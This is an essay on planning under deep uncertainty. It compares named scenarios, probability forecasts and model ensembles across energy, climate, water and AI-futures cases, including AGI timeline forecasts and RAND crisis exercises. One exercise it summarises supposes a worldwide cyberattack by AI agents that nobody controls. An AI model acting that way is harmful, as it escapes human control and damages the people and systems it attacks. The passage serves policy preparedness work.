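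Nearly cheapest paths did well in the electricity test, where the range of their costs included the cost of the real path. But Trutnevyte chose the limit of 23% above the lowest cost because that was the largest gap between the real path and the cheapest one. A planner in 1990 would have had to guess the limit. Other studies had allowed between 10% and 30%, and at the lower discount rate a limit of 10% would have excluded the real path. The test also used actual electricity demand, so it does not show whether the method would have worked if demand had been unexpected.

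Extreme assumptions have the best record in these cases. The Birmingham run without nuclear power showed the potential of gas, Friends of the Earth, which people at the time considered radical, came closer on demand than the government did, and Tyndall's "Red" scenario was closest for 2022. But hindsight makes extremes look better than they were, because reviewers notice the ones that turned out to be useful, and the 1978 Green Paper was both extreme and wrong. A planner at the time could not have known which extreme to believe, but could have included them all in an ensemble and seen which plans failed.

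None of these remedies would have put privatisation into a model unless somebody had thought of it. Once somebody had, even a crude stand-in might have helped, such as a higher discount rate to reflect that private investors usually want their money back sooner than a government does. The 1994 exercise did vary the rate, from 8% to as much as 25%, but by then the electricity industry was already private. A scenario writer in 1979 could have described a privatised industry in a paragraph of prose, but none of the early teams did.

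## Should futures be given probabilities?

In 1995, Britain's Department of Trade and Industry wrote that its scenarios would cover the "likely range" of outcomes, but it did not give a probability. A reader could have taken "likely" to mean 60% or 99%. Energy demand then fell outside the range, and without a number it is hard to tell whether the department was unlucky or had judged badly. Some critics find the same fault in both named scenarios and large ensembles. They argue that if planners don't say how likely any of their futures is, they leave out something the decision depends on.

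### The dispute over the IPCC's emissions scenarios

The best-known argument about giving futures probabilities concerns 40 greenhouse-gas emissions scenarios that the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, published in 2000. The IPCC described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts", and the team that wrote these refused to say how likely any of them was. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report by the US Climate Change Science Program, the team had adopted Shell's practice of starting from storylines, and people who work that way usually avoid probabilities. The team called its six main scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely.

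Global carbon emissions in 2100 were 30 billion tonnes in one of the six scenarios and 5.2 billion in another. Critics wanted to know how likely emissions were to end up above the first figure or below the second. A city might reasonably build a different sea wall if the chance of the high figure were 30% instead of 1%.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that experts should give scenarios probabilities. In the IPCC's (2007) summary of this view, decision makers will otherwise assign probabilities themselves, without the established techniques for controlling bias. *Global-Change Scenarios* found that many users did this, simply counting scenarios or treating every value in the range as equally likely. When a small set has a high, a middle and a low scenario, users tend to treat the middle one as a forecast, so many developers provide an even number.

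A scenario without a stated probability can also be used for purposes it wasn't written for. In 2003 the consulting firm Global Business Network wrote one for the US Defense Department in which Atlantic currents largely shut down and Europe was 6°F colder by 2020. The firm admitted that the scenario pushed the boundaries of what was plausible. A few weeks after the report came out, a London newspaper was using the scenario to criticise American climate policy. Giving it a probability of, say, 1% would likely have made that harder.

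Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, the first-named author of the 2000 scenarios, argued against assigning probabilities in 2001. According to the IPCC's summary, they objected that climate change involves deep uncertainty, so probabilities obtained from experts may misrepresent how little anyone knows. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made the argument at greater length in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accepted probabilities for the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, which researchers had estimated from temperature records going back to 1856. But they argued that the social forces behind emissions affect one another and change over time, and that the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth.

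They also answered Schneider's worry that politicians may invent convenient odds if experts give none, arguing that politicians may instead pick the expert whose odds suit them best. Both seem plausible, and neither is much of a reason for experts to give probabilities or withhold them.

### Do social choices have odds?

One objection to giving probabilities to narrative scenarios is that they don't define an exact set of futures. If a scenario has "high growth" and "more globalisation", it is unclear which futures its probability would cover. *Global-Change Scenarios* replied that scenario developers could at least describe one scenario as more likely than another.

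Another objection is that people react to forecasts. If experts gave very high emissions a 70% chance, governments might cut emissions and make the forecast wrong. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered such reactions largely unpredictable. But the problem would be serious only if the forecast strongly influenced governments and those governments strongly influenced global emissions. A frightening scenario without a probability might also prompt the same reaction.

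The deepest objection to giving futures probabilities is that nobody can know the odds of human choices. But *Global-Change Scenarios* pointed out that forecasters do give probabilities for population and economic growth. It said they did this badly or not at all for technological innovation. When forecasters know little, they can widen their ranges, though a range may become too wide to be useful.

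The report concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario is mainly about one or very few numbers, and weakest when it is a complex story. This seems right, and it counts against the 2000 team, which began with storylines but spent most of its later effort on emissions figures. Most users took the figures and ignored the stories.

Rebonato, Melin and Zhang have since tried to assign probabilities to climate policy itself in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025). They point out that an investor values an asset by averaging its possible future income, which is impossible without probabilities. They used two methods to estimate how fast governments will cut emissions. The first started from economists' recommendations and corrected them for how far governments have fallen short of such advice. The second did not use those recommendations and spread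 probability as evenly as a few facts and limits allowed. One limit was that the world is very unlikely to spend more on cutting emissions than it spends on health care, about 8–10% of its output.

The two methods gave similar results. Median warming by 2100 was about 2.75°C, the chance of more than 3°C was about 35–40%, and the chance of staying within 1.5°C was never more than a few per cent. Halving or almost doubling the carbon price used as an input changed the results relatively little. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both methods use the same spending limit and the same model of the climate and economy. The first method also assumes that governments will keep neglecting economists' advice, and the other side thinks that social choices of this kind have no known odds.

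### Using the record of past errors

The argument for probabilities is easier to make where forecasters have a long record of being wrong. Suppose the power company has kept twenty old forecasts of demand five years ahead, and actual demand was always between 0.8 and 1.2 times the forecast. If the next error is drawn from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21. It falls outside the old range only if it comes first or last:

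chance that the next outcome falls within the old range = 19 ÷ 21, or about 90%

A new forecast of 6 units would then have a 90% range of 4.8 to 7.2. The company can test the method on its own history by building a range from the first ten forecasts and counting how many of the next ten outcomes fall inside it. It should expect about eight. If only four fall inside, the company should not trust its ranges.

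Probabilities based on past forecast errors are reliable only if future errors resemble past ones. A record from before the data centres were built is a poor guide to how wrong a forecast of their demand might be. Five-year forecasts made in successive years also cover overlapping periods, so one recession can cause errors in several of them, and twenty such forecasts may contain much less information than twenty independent ones.

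Long-lived plants make this worse. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, lists reasons why uncertainty about energy emissions grows with time, among them changes in the economy, in geopolitics and in the cost of technology. The company therefore needs a separate record for each distance ahead. Twenty forecasts that each looked forty years ahead, without overlapping, would take 800 years to collect. (People who publish probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI have a short record too.)

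For the cost of a technology, forecasters can sometimes use a different regularity. Many manufactured products have become cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number ever made has doubled:

future cost = cost today × (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the fall in cost per doubling and n is the number of doublings. If modules became 20% cheaper with each doubling, three doublings would reduce a cost of 1 to 0.51. If similar products in the past had rates between 10% and 25%, the cost would be between 0.73 and 0.42. Analysts can also test these forecasts by forecasting from an earlier date with only the data available then.

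But the number of doublings depends on how many modules people buy, which depends partly on policy. The calculation therefore gives a probable range of costs within a scenario, such as one in which governments subsidise modules, but not the probability of the scenario itself. Dessai and Hulme saw considerable scope for combining scenarios with conditional probabilities of this general kind. They thought it was still unresolved whether probabilities help with adapting to climate change, and that the answer depends heavily on the purpose and timescale of the analysis.

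### Why a share of runs is not a probability

The share of failures in a large ensemble depends on the ranges the analysts choose, so it isn't a probability, though a manager could easily report it as one. The company's modules failed in 24% of runs, and that share rose to 35% when the analysts extended the range of equipment prices, although actual prices had not changed. More runs within the same ranges would measure the share more precisely without bringing it any closer to a probability.

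Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture, shows where the hidden weights enter. The share of futures in which a plan succeeds is

D = ∫ 1[the plan meets its target in s] p(s) ds

where s is a future, the bracket counts 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p(s) is how densely the analysts sampled around s. In the lecture's example, a dike meets its target in 70% of 1,000 futures sampled evenly from zero to two metres of sea-level rise. If the samples cluster around 0.3 to 0.7 metres, the same dike meets the same target in 90%.

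Even sampling can favour different outcomes depending on how the analysts express the quantity. Suppose they know only that the price of equipment will be between half and twice today's. If they sample the price evenly, it rises in two-thirds of the futures. If they instead evenly sample the amount of equipment that a million pounds will buy, which also lies between half and twice today's amount, the price rises in only one-third of the futures.

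Reweighting the runs afterwards does not show how likely the futures are. Guivarch and colleagues note that there is no objective truth against which to compare climate scenarios, so they define bias in an ensemble as a departure from the mix of assumptions that the analysts want for their study. Reweighting to correct that bias makes the ensemble fit its purpose better.

Doss-Gollin calls the claim that robust planning avoids probabilities "at best, incomplete". Leaving a future out has the same effect on the count as giving it no weight. Named scenarios have a milder version of the problem, since planners must think a scenario likely enough to be worth discussing. One remedy he describes, from his 2023 paper with Klaus Keller, is to state several probability distributions openly and call a plan robust only if it does well under all of them.

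Exploratory modellers can accept most of this. Lempert and colleagues say their methods allow for probabilities, but they distinguish two uses. A probability can be a factual claim about the world, which is supposed to have one right answer, or a way of summarising many runs. An example of the second use is the statement that policy A beats policy B under any distribution that puts more weight on high climate sensitivity than on low. That statement can be true even if nobody knows the right distribution. They worry that decision makers will mistake the second kind of probability for the first.

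### Asking for one probability instead of many

There is a compromise that uses the ensemble first and probabilities afterwards. The reserved site was an example, since it paid for itself on average only if the failure region was likely enough. The same calculation works for any hedge, such as a contract that caps the price of modules. Suppose the contract costs 1 in every future and saves 8 in the futures inside the failure region. If the probability of that region is p, then:

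average gain from the hedge = 8p − 1

The hedge pays on average when p is above 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. The managers therefore have to judge only one probability instead of a distribution for every uncertain quantity.

The failure region also has exact boundaries, which answers the objection that nobody can tell what the probability of a story covers. In "Sold Out", demand is at least 7 and equipment prices are at least 10% above today's. The company could estimate the two parts separately, giving high demand, say, a 30% chance and high prices a 40% chance. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 12%, and the company would narrowly reject the hedge. But a boom in data centres would push up equipment prices. If high prices had a 70% chance given high demand, the chance of both would be 21%, and the hedge would be a good buy. The managers now know to find out how closely demand and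 prices are connected.

When a plan can fail in two separate ways, the threshold becomes a line. If the hedge saved 8 in one region, with probability p, and 4 in another, with probability q, it would save more than its cost of 1 on average whenever 8p + 4q is more than 1. At p = 5%, q would have to be above 15%. Lempert and colleagues present a real chart of this type, from a 2002 study of climate policy by Lempert and Michael Schlesinger. Its axes are the probability of large climate damage and the probability of a highly variable climate, and it shows how likely each would have to be to justify abandoning a proposed robust strategy. Lempert and Schlesinger claimed that the choice of near-term policy depended on these two uncertainties and was largely insensitive to the others they considered.

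The compromise is not always worth the effort. Lempert and colleagues concede that starting from probabilities takes less computing, and is probably more useful, where science can set firm bounds on the problem or where there are few ways to hedge. The threshold also depends on the model, and if the hedge might save only 4, the region would have to be twice as likely to justify it. A company that would go bankrupt in "Sold Out" should probably buy the hedge even if the chance of that scenario is below 12.5%, because it would not survive long enough for gains and losses to average out. A manager who thinks the chance is somewhere between 5% and 30% still doesn't know whether to buy it.

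## Do people decide better with scenarios, forecasts or ensembles?

The power company's managers may choose a different plan depending on whether analysts show them a forecast, a few named scenarios or a chart of a thousand model runs. Researchers have tested this in experiments and workshops. They usually record what people chose, how confident they were or how useful they found the material, because finding out whether a long-term plan was good can take thirty years.

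### Scenarios against forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and very uncertain results. All participants used a decision-support tool that encouraged them to explore many options, but the tool presented scenarios to some and forecasts to others. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the people with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

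The presentation can change the decision, but whether it improves it depends on how good the forecast is. If the power company's engineers are right about demand, a manager who trusts their forecast and builds the large plant will do better than one who chooses the robust modules. The experiment also compared scenarios only with forecasts, so it doesn't show whether people decide better with four scenarios or four thousand.

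### Experts before and after a workshop

Real planners may behave differently from people in an experiment. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran workshops at three American transport agencies that were deciding what to build for freight over the next 30 years. The participants were executives, government planners and other specialists whom the researchers had invited for their knowledge of the region. At a state transport department they judged 16 possible investments, and at an ocean port they judged 15. These two workshops went as follows:

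1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario. The expert read it, discussed it with a group for a morning, and rated the investments for that scenario by dividing 100 points among them and vetoing the wasteful ones.
3. The experts answered the original questions again.
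4. After lunch they watched videos of all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted, and discussed which investments were useful in most of them.
5. They answered the same questions a third time.

Considering a single scenario shifted the experts' judgements of investments towards what their group had found in that scenario. At the port, 288 of 404 judgements changed after the morning session. Overall, 47% of these changes favoured the investment and 53% went against it. Where the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured it, and where the group had found it wasteful, 69% went against it.

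The questions were about what would actually happen over the next 30 years, and a randomly assigned scenario is no evidence that its events will occur. The shift therefore looks a lot like the influence of detailed stories that critics of scenarios worry about. Phadnis and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation: a scenario helps experts think of new reasons for or against an investment. These explanations are hard to separate here. The same people also supplied the votes and the judgements, so an expert who had become less supportive of a new rail line for some unrelated reason would have shown it in both.

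Experts who began with the highest level of certainty moved least. About 36% of their judgements changed in each workshop, against roughly three-quarters of the rest. If that holds generally, scenarios have the least effect on the confident managers whose picture of the business Wack most wanted to change. (Part of the difference comes from the scale, since someone who is already certain can't become more so.)

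At the third workshop, held at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure (the most flexible).

| Strategy | Choices before | Choices after all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
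| 1 (specific projects) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (money set aside) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

This is the best evidence that scenarios make experienced planners more willing to keep their options open, but it is weaker than the table suggests. There was no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, so nobody knows how many experts would have changed their choices after a day's discussion without scenarios. The questionnaire also pointed out which strategies were more flexible. The statistical test treated the two sets of 351 choices as independent, though the same 27 people made all of them. Finally, the experts gave up nothing by choosing flexibility, because they were not accountable for their advice, whereas the power company has to pay 0.5 to reserve its site.

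### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Practitioners often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. Phadnis and colleagues found two earlier experiments on this, with opposite results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share, and their ranges became wider after they used scenarios. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population 50 years ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

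Only the second experiment had a control group, which is a reason to give it more weight. But the MBA students chose issues they knew something about, while the undergraduates were asked about things such as the murder rate in Chicago in fifty years' time, which few undergraduates have thought much about. Someone who starts with no picture of the future may become more confident when given one.

In the transport workshops, average confidence hardly changed. At the port it was 81.1% before the scenarios and 81.4% after all of them, although 70% of the individual judgements had changed. At the state department, the experts called themselves highly certain in 46% of their judgements both before and after. Some of the changes in individual judgements may be noise, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question a week later. More judgements changed at the port,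 where the confidence scale had seven steps, than at the state department, where it had four.

None of these figures measures whether anyone's confidence was justified. A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow, and checking that requires comparing the old range with what actually happened.

Scenarios can also damage probability judgements in a way that can be detected without knowing the outcomes. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing experts' political forecasts, found that scenario exercises could make experts' probabilities less coherent. Suppose a manager gives high demand a 40% chance. She then reads three stories, each with a different cause of high demand, and gives them 25%, 20% and 15%. If the stories can't happen together, their chances add up to 60%, which is more than the 40% she gave high demand from any cause. Each story became easier to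 imagine when she read it, so she raised its probability without lowering the probability of the futures that had no story.

This matters if the power company's managers have to judge how likely "Sold Out" is before they buy a hedge against it. Managers who have just heard about full order books and missing transformers may overestimate the chance. It would probably be safer to ask them about demand and equipment prices first and tell them the story afterwards.

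### Three methods for the same water agency

The closest case to a direct comparison of named scenarios with ensembles comes from southern California. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency served about 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. Its 2005 plan relied on recycling waste water and refilling the groundwater, and left out climate change. RAND researchers held four workshops for the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) summarises the results.

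The first three workshops compared three ways of presenting the uncertainty:

- **Traditional scenarios.** The two axes were the climate and whether the agency met its recycling and groundwater goals. In a slightly warmer and wetter climate, there were no shortages either way. In a hotter and drier one, there were shortages in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and 42% if it missed them.
- **Probabilities.** The researchers weighted 21 climate models by how well each reproduced the past climate and how far it agreed with the others. If the agency met its goals, the chance of a shortage was 7%.
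- **An ensemble.** The researchers ran the plan in 200 futures. It cost more than $3.75 billion in 120 of them, and three conditions explained 70% of those failures. Rain declined, climate change strongly affected imported water, and less water than expected soaked into the ground.

The group discarded the probabilities early on because its members did not believe them, according to a later account by Raucher, Raucher and Kaatz (2015) in *Embracing Uncertainty*. Those who want experts to attach odds to scenarios should find this awkward, since a figure of 7% is no help to officials who don't trust the models behind it. The participants rated the other two methods as follows:

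| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Ensemble-derived scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The tie in the middle row is surprising, because the purpose of RDM is to improve the plan. The people running the workshops had helped develop the method, so some participants may have overstated its usefulness out of politeness, but that can't explain the last row.

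Participants in the fourth workshop saw RDM results presented in different ways and reported how their views had changed. 75% thought the agency's planners were better able to cope with climate change than they had believed before, and 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. Lempert doesn't say in the slides how many people these percentages represent. The second figure is a little worrying because participants may have seen a plan fail in 120 of 200 runs and read that share as a probability, though they may instead have learned something real about the climate.

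### Accurate boxes and understandable ones

Other users have found computed scenarios useful but hard to follow. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) interviewed experts about computed scenarios and scenarios that people had chosen by discussion. The experts found the ones chosen by discussion easier to understand, and most useful for working out what a problem involves. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and making choices.

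The same study included two experiments on a way to make computed scenarios both simpler and more accurate. Instead of limiting each quantity separately, an algorithm can combine several into one condition. For the power company's modules, one such condition catches all 24 failures:

D ÷ 10 + f ≥ 1.9

Here D is demand and f is the equipment price. The condition holds in 28 of the 100 futures, and 24 of those (86%) are failures. An ordinary box of the same size, with demand of at least 7 and prices of at least 0.9, includes only 22 of the 24 failures.

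Participants preferred the added accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined quantities were similar in kind. A manager can picture demand from data centres plus demand from homes, but not a tenth of demand plus a price multiplier, even if that combination describes the failures better. These experiments measured which scenarios people liked, and people might like a scenario without making better use of it.

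### What the water agency did next

It is unclear how much the ensemble changed the agency's decisions. Lempert reported that it had helped the agency decide to invest more in water efficiency in the near term and to monitor how its plan performed. In a research brief, RAND called the analysis "very helpful" to the agency. Raucher and colleagues contradict themselves in a later account for water utilities, writing first that officials expanded their investments in recycled water and desalination because of the RDM results, and then that the additional analysis did not affect the officials' final decision.

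Richard Atwater, who ran the agency at the time, could not tell whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because a respected outside organisation had led the discussions. The same account describes regular meetings with all the major stakeholders as the most useful part of the process. The four workshops can't separate these effects because RAND staff led the sessions on every method.

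Although participants rated the ensemble more useful for planning, the agency dropped RDM when the study ended and went back to scenario planning, which its staff could run and explain by themselves. It did so mainly because RDM was harder and more expensive. Officials needed a consultant to explain the charts. They had also wanted a short list of threats to use as signposts, but the analysts found no small set when they widened the search to more than 2,000 combinations. Raucher and colleagues trace the three main threats to nine scenarios in the original plan, but in Lempert's slides they come from the 200 runs.

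### Does anyone check how the plans turned out?

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 works on how scenarios perform in practice and found "little compelling evidence" for the benefits that people often claim. It found no study that had thoroughly tested whether organisations had more robust strategies after using scenarios. Lempert and three RAND colleagues, who had good reason to want a more favourable result, did the research for the review.

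Much of the evidence in the review concerns people's impressions. In one study, participants rated their own conversation skills more highly after a scenario project. In another, researchers observed a Dutch planning institute and found three contradictory interpretations of the scenario axes within one project. If people working on the same project disagree about what its axes mean, it is hard to tell what a comparison of "scenarios" with something else is measuring.

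The review also covers a comparison of 22 scenario exercises, half of which included a sudden break with past trends. Ten of those eleven came from an intuitive process, and none were built on a model. This supports the view that stories are better than models at introducing causes that the equations leave out. The comparison doesn't show whether the people who read those stories were better prepared.

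Only one study in the review linked scenarios to how organisations performed. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) looked at British water companies and IT consultancies, and found that those using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that success may instead lead firms to use scenarios, because successful firms can more easily spare the time. They also explain that such studies are rare because firms seldom publicise how they plan, and because so many other things affect a firm's results that the effect of the planning method is hard to isolate. Their own workshops examined only what experts recommended, not how organisations later performed.

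Stories that follow a decision to its outcome tend to be chosen because of that outcome. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* retells one about a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, and had reduced their dependence on it. The credit union survived when Enron collapsed in 2001. If Enron had prospered, reducing that dependence might have slowed the credit union's growth, and the story would probably not have been written.

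## How do planners now reason about AI futures?

Some writers of advanced AI scenarios have borrowed directly from energy planners. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out five scenarios for decisions under deep uncertainty. Their institute, the Centre for Future Generations, drew on Shell's energy scenarios and on the IPCC's newer climate pathways, which combine stories with figures. Many AI scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do most paid work at least as well as people.

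Named scenarios and probability forecasts are now common in planning for AI. Exploratory modelling has been proposed several times, but examples of its use are hard to find.

### Scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario gives AI systems scores from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, memory and control of robots. Eight variants change some of the abilities separately. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory lags. The scenarios are meant as a baseline for governments in general, not as a test of any particular policy.

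Hobbs and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities because they thought the evidence could not rule any of them out. But they reported that the experts they consulted expected performance in line with the two middle scenarios. A reader who wants a forecast can easily treat that as one, even though the set has an even number of scenarios and so no single middle one.

To make the scenarios concrete, they extrapolated the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. For software tasks, the horizon at a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. In "Progress Accelerates", each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. If that means 10% less time, the horizon doubles about 15 times between October 2025 and June 2030, instead of 8 times at a steady pace, and the tasks end up more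 than a hundred times longer. The doublings also get so close together that any number of them fits into 70 months:

7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70

Hobbs and colleagues sensibly gave the result for software only as "more than a month".

AI scenarios also go out of date quickly. The OECD set used evidence up to October 2025. By the time it was published in February 2026, the best systems could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). AI progress on software tasks had continued past the level the OECD team started from, though progress could still stall later.

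The five scenarios from the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, differ in the pace of AI progress, but also in who controls AI systems and can use them, how secure they are, how widely people adopt them, how many jobs they replace, and how far countries cooperate. A planner who looked only at capability would treat "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" as the same future, because both have the lowest score for AI capability. But in "Open Frontier", systems that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, and malicious use is widespread.

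The office built its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 set keeps many of the same themes but has six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 possible combinations. Nobody has examined most of these, and some would make no sense.

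One of the missing combinations that may matter is very capable AI with low adoption. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but the office acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could keep adoption low. A ministry planning for job losses would presumably want to test this combination. The British energy scenarios had a similar gap and missed the dash for gas because hardly anyone had tried the right combination.

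All five scenarios leave out British policy so that departments can test their own policies against them. NESO's pathways for the electricity grid instead assume that climate policy succeeds. The office says departments across government have used the earlier set to stress-test policies. That shows there is demand for the scenarios, but not that the policies improved.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is closer to a forecast. It tells one detailed story with two endings, which depend on whether the leading American developer slows down, and it holds most other things fixed. The project wrote it to show readers what very fast progress might look like, not to test a particular plan. Because the story includes dates, the project could later grade it against events, which would be much harder with "Slow Burn". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario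 Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025 *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND uses named scenarios as exercises. Players act as senior American national security officials, discuss a crisis for two hours and advise the president on a response. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of these sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the project. That comes to about 13 players per session.

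In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have already built it and asks Washington for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario in the series as both a crisis and a signpost on the way to a world changed by AI.

Another scenario starts with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, reported on four sessions in which players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. The conclusions were that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly and that it has to prepare before the crisis. A cost formula would probably not have produced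 the first conclusion.

The 52 sessions differ from a large ensemble in more than size. In exploratory modelling, the plan stays the same while the future varies. In the sessions, each scenario was played about six times on average, so much of the variation came from the players. The sessions can show that officials would argue about whom to blame, but not in which futures a given response would work.

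RAND has continued the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

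### When do forecasters expect AGI?

The dates below come from a review of AGI forecasts that Sarma and colleagues wrote for RAND, which contains no new data. Language models drafted most of the text, while the researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the drafts. The researchers found that the models had sometimes cited papers that did not exist, and they checked every reference against the original.

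| Who | What has to happen | Central date | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2030 | Late 2025 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AI meets the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 | Early 2026 |
| AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | 2023 |
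| AI researchers | Machines fully automate human labour | 2116 | 2023 |

The AI researchers' two dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. For labour to be fully automated, somebody has to build the machines and firms have to use them, which explains part of the gap, but the question's wording probably matters too. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people use it widely and when it changes the economy. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

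People in the same organisation who look at the same data also reach very different dates, according to Sarma and colleagues, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. They cite a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey on a much narrower question, whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it 30%. The forecasts also change quickly. The researchers' median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later, while Metaculus users moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal but the specific dates unreliable, because the methods have no track record on AGI and their results depend heavily on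 uncertain inputs.

The closest thing to a track record for AGI forecasts comes from shorter-term questions. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests, including one of difficult mathematics problems. Both AI experts and generalists with good forecasting records underestimated the progress. This is weak evidence that forecasts put AGI too late, because results on a mathematics test may be of little use in predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

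Forecasts may also affect the outcomes they predict. A forecast of very high emissions might help prevent them, while a forecast of early AGI may bring AGI closer by attracting money and staff. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the observation that chips were improving at a regular pace, which the industry later adopted as a target.

### Two uses for the same model runs

Some forecasts of AGI come from simulations. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* model, projects when developers will have as much computing power as AGI is estimated to need, based on comparisons with the human brain. It uses probability distributions for uncertain inputs, such as how much computing is needed and how much developers will spend, to produce a probability for each year. Cotra's median was about 2050, but people who have put newer trends into such models get central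 dates around 2030.

This looks a lot like exploratory modelling, because both methods sample uncertain inputs and run a model many times. The difference is in what they report. Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks of 16 hours, and a dangerous ability will appear once they can complete tasks of 128, 512 or 2,048 hours. That takes 3, 5 or 7 doublings. If each doubling takes 4, 7 or 10 months, the ability appears after this many months (the figures are invented):

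| Time per doubling | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 7 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 7 months | 21 | 35 | 49 |
| 10 months | 30 | 50 | 70 |

A forecaster gives each future a weight. With equal weights, the median date is 30 months away. If the fastest pace gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, the median is 28 months away. If the slowest pace gets 60% instead, it is 35 months away.

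An exploratory modeller starts with a plan, such as a government laboratory for testing AI systems that will take 24 months to set up. The laboratory is late in three of the nine futures, those with dates of 12, 20 and 21 months. If the government can set it up in 18 months, it is late in only one. These results don't depend on the weights the forecaster chose.

A minister who looked only at the median would approve the 24-month plan under all three sets of weights. But the chance that the laboratory is late is 47% if the fastest pace gets most of the weight and 20% if the slowest does. Forecasters who publish the full distribution give the minister enough to work this out, provided the minister asks about the plan as well as the date.

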